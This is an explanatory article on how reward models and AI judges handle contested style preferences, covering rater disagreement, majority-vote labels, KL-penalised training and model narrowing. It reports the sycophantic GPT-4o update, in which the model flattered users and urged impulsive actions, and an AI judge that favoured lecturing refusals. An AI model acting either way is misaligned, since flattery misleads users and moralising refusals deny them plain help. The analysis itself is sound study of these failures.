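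Accounting for a reader's taste can help a reward predict that reader's scores, but how much it helps depends on why readers differ. If raters have a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with themselves, a reward that perfectly predicts the group's average has a correlation of √0.4 = 0.63 with one reader's scores. A reward that also accounted for the reader's taste could reach √0.8 = 0.89. If raters' correlation with themselves is only 0.45, accounting for taste would raise the figure from 0.63 to just 0.67, because most of the difference between raters is random variation in their own ratings. Markiewicz and colleagues' raters, who labelled influence techniques in dialogues, were closer to this second case. Their alphas were 0.33 with each other and 0.44 with themselves. Treating these as correlations gives 0.57 for a reward that predicts the average and 0.66 for one that also accounts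 for the reader's taste.

The same holds for choices. A developer could ask a million people about the ticket replies and find that almost exactly 60% prefer the warm one, but a reward based only on the replies still couldn't match more than about 60% of individual choices. If the other 40% always want brevity, a reward that also used information about who was choosing could match every choice, but if everyone picks the warm reply at random six times in ten, no reward can do better than 60%.

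Knowing the situation can raise the ceiling too. In the earlier example of the file request, 61% of raters who saw only the sentence called it polite, so 61% was the best possible accuracy. Some of them had imagined a stranger, some a close friend and some a subordinate. If the reward and the raters both know which of these the hearer is, it can answer "polite" for a stranger and "not polite" for a friend, and guess for a subordinate. With the same mix of hearers, its best accuracy is

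0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79

Adding more raters also doesn't settle whose average a developer should use. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looks at comparisons of AI replies, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. In 2,885 of these comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of those 2,885, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

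Two raters of each kind are too few for this result to show the large difference between experts and crowdworkers that Jha sees in it. Suppose that experts and crowdworkers have identical preferences and that 80% of them favour the same reply in every pair. Two experts will both pick the popular reply 64% of the time and both pick the other one 4% of the time, and so will two crowdworkers. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers do too, the experts and crowdworkers will pick opposite replies 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² = 11% of the time, which is more than Jha found. A better test would check whether an expert agrees with another expert more often than with a crowdworker.

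The evidence of such a difference is stronger for tone. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed with each other far more than with the crowd on whether a reply dismisses someone's emotions. If that gap reflects a real difference in how the two groups hear such replies, hiring a thousand more crowdworkers would only give a more precise estimate of the crowd's average judgment. A reward could then match that average almost perfectly and still miss replies that the experts find dismissive.

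## What reward models and AI judges do with contested style judgments

Most public preference datasets give a reward model one label for each pair of replies. That label is either one person's judgment or the majority vote of several people. Neither kind of label shows how divided people are about a particular pair, but the two affect the reward differently.

### What the training formula does with a split vote

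A Bradley-Terry model learns by reducing a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the choice people made. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

loss = −ln P(chosen reply preferred) = ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

For the two ticket replies, let d be the warm reply's score minus the curt reply's score. If the dataset keeps all 100 votes, 60 of them for the warm reply, the total loss is

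60 × ln(1 + e^−d) + 40 × ln(1 + e^d)

The total loss is 69.3 when the lead d is 0, 67.3 when it is 0.41, and 92.7 when it is 2. A large lead adds more loss on the 40 votes for the curt reply than it removes on the other 60, so training settles on 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference.

A majority label records only that most raters preferred the warm reply, so the second term of the loss disappears. The loss for the pair is then 0.51 when d is 0.41, 0.13 when d is 2, and 0.007 when d is 5. Because a larger d always lowers the loss, training on this pair alone would keep increasing d for as long as it ran.

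In practice a reward model learns from many similar pairs, and these limit the lead. Suppose a dataset has thousands of pairs like this one, 60% of people prefer the warm reply in each, and a different panel judges every pair. Some panels will favour the curt reply by chance. The larger the panels, the less often this happens:

| Raters per pair | Majority labels for the warm reply | Lead the reward model learns |
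|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.7 |

The way a developer combines raters' votes can change what a reward model learns, even when people's opinions stay the same. If 60% of people prefer one reply, a majority of 25 raters will favor it about 85% of the time, so a model trained only on majority labels learns an 85/15 split instead of 60/40. Using a single rater per pair would preserve the 60/40 split on average. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids the problem by training on the share of votes each reply received.

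### Where raters diverge

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies, with four raters per pair choosing a reply and marking it as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters scoring each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters preferred different replies, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

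The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and labelled the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Disagreements over refusals made up most of the rest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from differences between people rather than rater error.

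That conclusion is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The samples had only 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, so the 38% could easily be off by ten points. The researchers also labelled only diverging pairs, with no pairs on which raters agreed for comparison. If 40% of all chatbot reply pairs differ noticeably in length, finding a length difference in 38% of the diverging pairs doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. Nobody asked the raters to judge the same pairs again, so some of the apparent differences in taste may be random variation in each rater's judgments from one occasion to the next.

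Warmth and politeness don't appear among the study's causes of disagreement. "Aesthetic taste" mostly concerns creative writing, such as two recipes for refried beans written in the style of "Jabberwocky". The study is therefore good evidence that people disagree about style in the broad sense, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree about tone.

### Equally decisive on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on about 500 new pairs. They measured decisiveness as the probability that the model gave to whichever reply it scored higher, so 0.5 would be complete indecision. These are the results for MultiPref:

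| Raters' votes on the pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |

The model trained on majority labels was as decisive when raters diverged as when they agreed, though on HelpSteer2 it was slightly less decisive on divided pairs (0.722 against 0.751). It was also less decisive when raters agreed on a tie, so it had learned something about which replies are similar. But the warm and curt ticket replies are not similar, and a model can easily detect the difference between them without learning that people disagree about which is better.

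Training on every vote made the model less confident overall, as the formula predicts, and brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. With majority labels, the MultiPref model's average confidence was 76%, but it matched raters' choices only 66% of the time. With every vote, both figures were about 65%. The gaps between the model's scores still didn't identify which pairs divided raters. When one divided pair and one agreed pair were picked at random, the divided pair had the smaller gap 44% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

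A single score per reply can represent a 60/40 split as a gap of 0.41 between the scores, so the formula doesn't make this failure inevitable. But single scores can't distinguish two replies that everybody finds equally good from two that divide people down the middle, since the right gap is zero in both cases. Rewards that predict a spread of opinion can make this distinction.

An AI judge behaved similarly. When allowed to declare a tie, it named a winner on 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often on divided pairs (57%) than on agreed ones (65%).

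The AI judge also had consistent preferences on questions people disagreed about. When both replies refused a request but only one criticised the user or the request, the judge preferred the critical refusal 65% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Those percentages could come from as few as 20 comparisons, but an assistant trained with a judge that has this preference would learn to lecture people.

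### WritingPreferenceBench

Reward models might do better if style were the only difference between two replies. To test this, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, from poems and stories to product reviews. They removed texts with bad grammar or factual errors and tried to match the texts in each pair for length, so that they would differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect.

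Four standard reward models, which output only a score, chose the text people preferred 52.7% of the time on average. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing did so 81.8% of the time. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning.

The 81.8% is one reasoning model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the two other reasoning models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The average over all three models and both languages is about 65%. Scores also varied among the standard models behind the 52.7%, one of which scored 62.6% in English, far above chance on 1,200 pairs. Two other standard models have English scores that match each other in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error.

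How the researchers chose the pairs matters even more. Three trained raters scored each text from 0 to 3. The researchers included a pair in the benchmark only if at least two raters agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The agreement rule is weak, because with three raters and two texts, at least two must agree unless somebody scores the texts equally. The required gap in scores is stricter. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the others 1.6, roughly the difference between publishable work and a competent or formulaic text.

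A high score on these pairs therefore shows that a model can apply the standard of a few people who trained for eight hours on the same scale, in cases where they saw a clear difference. It doesn't show that the model can handle close cases or predict what other readers would like. The test of politeness on the top and bottom quarters of the Wikipedia requests had the same limitation. Some pairs may not be matters of taste, since the lowest scores on the scale also cover awkward word choice and texts in the wrong language.

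Low scores are more informative because the selection removed many of the close cases, so disagreement among raters can't easily explain a score of 50%. The loose length matching can't explain it either. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, so even a crude preference for longer texts might have raised a model's score.

### Newer results

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists the model that scored 81.8% at 59.8%. Its figure for another reasoning model is close to the original (57.4% against 56.8%), so the test as a whole doesn't seem to have changed. The order of the texts might explain part of the gap, since swapping the two replies changed the first model's score by 12 points on a different benchmark. The paper's own model, which writes a rubric before judging, scored highest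 at 63.2%.

AI judges have had similar trouble. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of about 260 WritingPreferenceBench pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 59.1%, and Qwen3-32B 63.9% with reasoning and 61.6% without. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so reasoning may have made no difference. Newer models may do better.

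*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, using 4,388 replies in controlled styles. The best of 24 reward models was right on 70% of pairs. Reward models that generate text before scoring became much less accurate on writing tasks, the opposite of what WritingPreferenceBench seemed to show. Together, these results give little reason to think that reward models need reasoning to judge style.

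### Consistent judges

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, and they often agree with one another at least as well as people do. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the same judge repeated its verdict 86% of the time and that different judges agreed 76% of the time. It compares the 86% with kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 for people, but kappa, unlike raw agreement, corrects for chance. If judges choose each reply about half the time, 86% corresponds to a kappa of 0.72 and 76% to 0.52, which would put agreement between different judges within the human range.

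Agreement beyond the human level could mean that AI judges measure the same thing people do, but with less noise, or that they share a bias.

The best evidence that style can be measured comes from asking judges about one quality at a time. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare some 50,000 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two home-workout plans was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

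Human raters showed the same pattern. Seven raters judged 21 cases on which AI judges had disagreed. Pairs of raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time but on the attributes 92.8% of the time. This fits the distinction between perceived and preferred tone.

The AI judges' disagreements were also systematic. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Each judge's weights were nearly the same in different halves of the data, but they differed between judges. For instance, one version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

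The 85.9% somewhat overstates agreement because it leaves out two judges that were badly affected by the order of the replies, and counts a comparison only if each of the two remaining judges gave the same answer in both orders. Agreement also varied by attribute. When the judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64% of the time on which reply was more factually accurate, perhaps because a judge that prefers a reply overall also tends to rate it as more accurate.

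### Shared bias

Agreement alone can't show that judges measure the right thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of researchers who classified violence on television. Their coders agreed well, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A better test compares three figures: how well two AI judges agree, how well two people agree, and how well a judge agrees with a person. Suppose each judge's score consists of a signal that all the judges share plus that judge's own noise, and that people's scores work the same way. Then

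correlation between the two shared signals = r(judge, person) / √(r(judge, judge) × r(person, person))

If AI judges were simply less noisy than people, this would equal 1 however noisy the people were.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three figures for 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and five AI judges. The last column shows the formula applied to the paper's results.

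| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Shared signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Invented facts | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On linguistic acceptability, the question closest to style, the AI judges agreed with each other as well as people did, but their consensus was largely different from the human one. Averaging more judges wouldn't close this gap, because it removes each judge's own noise but leaves their shared signal unchanged. The gap may be smaller in English, which most models know better than Odia or Malayalam.

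A judge that disagrees with popular opinion may be right about a fact, but not about how readers perceive tone. If readers consistently hear a reply as cold and ten AI judges call it warm, the judges are wrong about those readers. This may have happened with Kumar and colleagues' three models, which agreed well with one another but missed what experts found dismissive.

However, some of the evidence for shared bias is weaker than it looks. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people scored legal arguments. Agreement on comprehensiveness, measured by alpha, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, and the judges' correlations with the human consensus were only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow their own pattern rather than human judgment. But if one person's reliability is 0.09, the average of three has a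 reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. Much of the gap between the judges and the human consensus could come from noise in the human scores.

Wrong labels can also make judges seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

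Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Five smaller models were each used with two kinds of prompt, making a panel of ten judges. Their ρ was 0.21, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

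The three large models scored about 92%, so there were few errors to correlate. Suppose that 4% of the test labels are wrong and that each judge makes independent mistakes on another 4% of pairs. Each judge would then score about 92%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the mislabeled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly affect ρ for the panel of smaller models, but those models make many more errors of their own.

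On a second dataset, which concerns safety, the three large models were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Voting did not improve accuracy there, whether the errors came from the judges or the labels.

AI judges seem fairly good at detecting how two replies differ, but they pick a winner using weights that may not match any person's. A developer can correct those weights more easily than how well a judge detects differences. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to human and benchmark labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

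### Predicting that people will disagree

An AI judge that can't settle a question of taste could still be useful if it predicted that people would disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict what share of raters would choose each label, using data on hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2's preferences between chatbot replies. It compares ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which have had extra training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

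On texts that strongly divided people, the reasoning models' predictions were worse in 82% of the comparisons. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step usually improved its predictions, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. In the sample of answers that Ni and colleagues read, those from reasoning models tended to presuppose that everybody would apply the instructions the same way, while those from ordinary models took into account how people's backgrounds differ. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage that assumption.

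For the HelpSteer2 pairs that divided raters most, the reasoning models' predictions were off by 24 percentage points on average when they were given no examples. Ordinary models were off by 27 points when answering directly and 20 when thinking step by step. Answering "50%" every time would have done better, with an error of at most 17 points, because the researchers had selected pairs on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters. A small model trained on thousands of human votes was off by only 9 points.

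### How to read an accuracy claim

A reward model's rate of agreement with human judgments of style means little unless we know who the judges were. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred passages by expert human writers to passages from prompted AI models, while 516 other college-educated readers preferred the AI's writing. Two reward models, each trained on one group's judgments, could both predict their own group's preferences well and still favor opposite passages.

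Xu, Santosh and Plank's *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis which found that the developers of major models almost stopped describing their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

Dropping the pairs that people disagree about can change a reward model's measured accuracy substantially. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the pairs that people agree about and no better than chance on the rest. If 39% of the pairs are divided, as in MultiPref, its accuracy is 0.61 × 90% + 0.39 × 50% = 74% on the full set and 90% without the divided pairs. This filtering is common. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on pairs with high agreement. That is reasonable for checking whether a model can recognise a better answer, but the resulting score doesn't measure how the model handles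 contested style.

The 70% also has to be compared with the ceiling for the same pairs and the same kind of label. For Lv and colleagues' research reports, that ceiling could be anywhere from 71% to 92%, so 70% could be nearly perfect or fairly poor.

Then there is the margin of error. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 70% on 500 pairs has a margin of error of 4 points, so a rival at 72% may be no better. A comparison is more precise when both models judge the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the gap between their scores. If they disagree on 40 of the 500 pairs and the rival is right on 25 of those, it leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

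Ten AI judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but many repeat the same information, so the number that matters here is the number of pairs. When Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 pairs from one part of their data, treating every vote as independent made a difference look statistically significant in 79% of the sets. Counting each pair once reduced this to 52%.

Scores for separate categories need the most caution. Ying and colleagues describe reward models as unstable across genres, partly because one model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the two models apparently judged 2 and 9 of 11 pairs correctly. With only 11 pairs, a model that guesses at random has a margin of error of about 30 points on either side of 50%.

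## Training toward one style, and the alternatives

A reward can describe people's preferences accurately and still produce a model that ignores many of them. If 60% of people prefer the warm ticket reply to the curt one, an accurate reward scores the warm reply slightly higher. Training can turn that small difference in score into a much larger difference in how often the model writes each kind of reply.

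### How a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2

Developers rarely train a model on the reward alone, because the model would learn to exploit the reward's flaws. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β is the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution. Each reply's new probability is proportional to

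old probability × e^(reward / β)

The warm reply's lead is ln(60/40), so training multiplies the odds of a warm reply by (60/40)^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model would write warmly, given how often the starting model did.

| Penalty strength β | Starting model warm 50% of the time | Starting model warm 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
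| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

If the starting model uses both styles equally often, a penalty strength of 1 reproduces people's preferences exactly. At a strength of 0.1, the model writes the curt reply less than 2% of the time. If the starting model rarely writes warmly, even a strength of 1 gives the wrong proportions, because the penalty keeps the model close to its original mix of styles.

Xiao, Li and colleagues show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this happens even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method Lambert describes.) In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", there is no penalty and a 51% preference is enough for the model to write only the majority's choice. These results describe a model that has finished training. Developers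 can stop earlier, which leaves the output less extreme.

Exaggerating the reward has the same effect as weakening the penalty, because the solution depends only on the reward divided by β. A reward model trained on the majority votes of 25 raters learns a lead of about 1.7 for the warm reply instead of 0.41. With β at 0.5, the trained model would write warmly 97% of the time instead of 69%.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output, chosen so that the best solution is a 60/40 split regardless of what the starting model did. In their experiments, this reduced the mismatch between the model's output and the reward's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, both small by current standards.

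Matching the proportions doesn't necessarily please more people, though. Suppose that 60 of 100 users always want warmth and 40 always want brevity. A model that always writes warmly suits 60 of them. One that writes warmly 60% of the time and briefly otherwise, without knowing who is asking, suits 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 on average. Following the majority is therefore the better policy for a single reply, but the same 40 people never get the style they want, and they may never learn that the model could have answered differently.

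### A compromise that suits nobody

Warmth also comes in degrees. Suppose half the users want a warmth of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other half want 4. Each user gives a reply 5 points if its warmth is exactly right, and 2 points fewer for every step away.

| Warmth of the reply | Rating from users who want 2 | Rating from users who want 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
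| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Adjusted to the user | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A reward trained on average ratings can't distinguish the first three rows. If people are more lenient about small misses, giving 4 points to a reply one step off and 1 point to a reply two steps off, the compromise gets the highest average, 4 against 3. Training would then push the model toward a warmth of 3, which nobody asked for.

Comparisons don't solve this. When users choose between warmth 2 and warmth 3, half pick each, and the same happens with 3 and 4. The reward model therefore scores all three equally, and the trained model keeps whatever warmth it started with. If slightly more than half of the users want 4, warmer replies score slightly higher, and training with a weak penalty magnifies that lead.

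### Do raters prefer the familiar?

The examples so far assume that training starts from real differences in what people want. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour familiar text. They model the reward as

reward = usefulness + α × log-probability of the reply under a base model

A base model gives higher probabilities to more typical text, so a positive α means that raters reward typicality for its own sake. The researchers compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompts, with equal ratings for correctness, and found that raters judged more typical replies more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

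If two styles are equally useful, this bias alone makes training favour the more common one. Training raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. For example, with α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the power is 3, and a model that initially wrote warmly 60% of the time would end up doing so 77% of the time.

The direction of the bias is better established than its size. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, which would make the power about 1.06 when β is 0.1. Equally correct replies can also differ in clarity and completeness, so some of the apparent preference for typical replies may be a preference for good writing.

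The researchers also propose a remedy that needs no training. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time, but it gives different jokes when asked once for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this kind of prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts. So training had made the alternatives less likely without removing them.

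Asking the model to vary its style from one conversation to the next is less promising. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls produced the same option. A developer who wants half the replies to be warm would do better to have ordinary software pick the style at random and tell the model which one to use.

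### How much models have narrowed

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They compared the replies using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most replies to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

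Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request are bound to have similar embeddings. They collected pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still had a similarity score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some narrowing remains after this correction. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also tend to choose the same ideas, such as comparing time to a river.

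The finding that models tend to compare time to a river still holds despite the criticism. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies used a river, compared with 90.2% in Jiang and colleagues' data.

All of this mostly concerns ideas rather than style. Qiu and colleagues asked raters to judge how similar pairs of replies were. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.14 with the raters' judgments of form, too low to distinguish from zero. The researchers therefore compared 15 open models released between 2024 and 2026 using 25 measures, from word frequency to the use of headings.

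Each model's replies became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures where their variety changed significantly. But differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where those differences changed. Stock openings and closings were especially distinctive of each model. In a wider set of 18 models, two models' openings to the same request differed almost as much as the openings of two replies picked at random, while a single model's openings hardly varied.

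Each model therefore seems to be settling into its own style. The comparison is descriptive, since the models also changed in size and design between releases, and it doesn't show that rewards are responsible. Qiu and colleagues followed two training pipelines stage by stage and found that many of the distinctive conventions became pronounced while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then made the models' answers more similar in meaning but made some of their formatting and closing lines more different.

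*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models vary more than the human texts they are supposed to match. The stage at which variety shrinks also differs between model families. The formula for magnification describes what a reward can do to style, but the reward isn't necessarily the cause when a model is monotonous.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

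OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over training in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the update was meant to improve the model's "default personality". Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

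OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

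Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a model learns to earn approval by flattering people, its score will rise on a test that counts approval. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but no more likely to reveal the problem.

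It is uncertain how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It published no comparison of versions with and without the new reward. The case also involves more than tone, because urging someone to act on impulse is bad advice in any tone.

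It does show that preferred tone can be measured quite well and still be a bad target. People liked the individual replies, but OpenAI concluded that it had paid too little attention to how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's personality even if user tests look good.

### Penalising only the extremes

One alternative is to reward style only where people clearly agree. Raters often agreed about the rudest Wikipedia requests but hardly ever about those in the middle. A developer could therefore subtract a point from replies that nearly everybody calls rude and give all others the same score for politeness.

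Under the formula for the trained model, with β at 0.1, a one-point penalty divides the odds of a rude reply by e^10, or about 22,000. The warm and curt ticket replies both avoid the penalty, so their odds relative to each other stay as they were in the starting model. Training can't amplify a slight preference between them because the reward doesn't include it.

The developer then keeps the starting model's style, including the noun-heavy prose that instruction tuning seems to encourage. That style may be no better than what raters would have chosen. The method also can't catch an extreme that people enjoy. Most users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o apparently liked it, so a rule that requires nearly everyone to object would have missed it.

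Someone also has to decide whose agreement counts, since a penalty based on the crowd's verdict would miss many replies that experts find dismissive.

### Stating the situation and scoring against it

A developer could also tell the model and the judge what the situation calls for. For example, the developer could ask the judge which ticket reply better fits the instruction "Reassure a nervous first-time flyer in two or three friendly sentences," instead of just asking which reply is better. The judge then doesn't have to guess who is asking or what they want.

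*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign of how much this can help. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. The same model then picked the better answer 72% to 76% of the time without seeing the list, depending on the topic, and 98% to 99% of the time with it.

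This was an easy test. Gemini judged answers that it had written to follow or avoid the same list. Human raters scored how well the answers met the list from 1 to 5, and the averages were about 4.9 for answers written to follow it and 1.5 for those written to avoid it. The lists also mostly concern content, such as whether an answer about trouble at work discusses communication with a supervisor. The result shows that a stated target removes doubt about what the person wants, but not that a judge can measure warmth once someone has asked for it.

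*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests style more directly. Judges saw a sample text and chose which of two other texts was closer to it in style. When one was by the same author and the other was a different kind of writing, such as a news report instead of song lyrics, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 96% of the time. That suggests a model can recognise a register from an example. But a simple measure of overlapping words and phrases scored 87%, so much of the difference was in the vocabulary, which depends on topic as well as register.

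Even a perfect judge would need to be told the situation, and a traveller who types "can I fix my name" rarely adds that she is nervous. If the airline's software infers her mood from the message, the inference may be wrong, and the model will then receive a high reward for reassuring someone who only wanted to know the fee. Readers may also disagree about whether "don't worry" is friendly.

### Predicting the spread as well as the mean

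A reward model could also predict how widely ratings will vary. In the warmth example, a reply at warmth 3 gets 3 points from everybody, while a reply at warmth 2 gets 5 from half the users and 1 from the rest. Both average 3 points, but the standard deviations are 0 and 2. A model that predicts both the mean and the standard deviation can distinguish a reply that everyone finds acceptable from one that some love and others dislike.

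It is less obvious how the developer should use the standard deviation of the ratings. If the developer subtracts half of it from the mean, a reply that everyone rates 3 keeps its score, while a reply with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2 drops to 2. This reduces the risk of annoying anybody, but it also pushes the model toward a compromise that suits nobody. It may be better to ignore small differences in reward when people are likely to disagree, or to let the assistant ask the user what they prefer.

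Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average rating when raters disagreed or when the replies were of similar quality.

Part of that drop would occur even with a perfect reward, because the noise ceiling is lower in both cases. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point around a reply's true score, a perfect reward would have a correlation of 0.93 with averages of 25 ratings when the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation would be only 0.45 if that standard deviation were 0.1.

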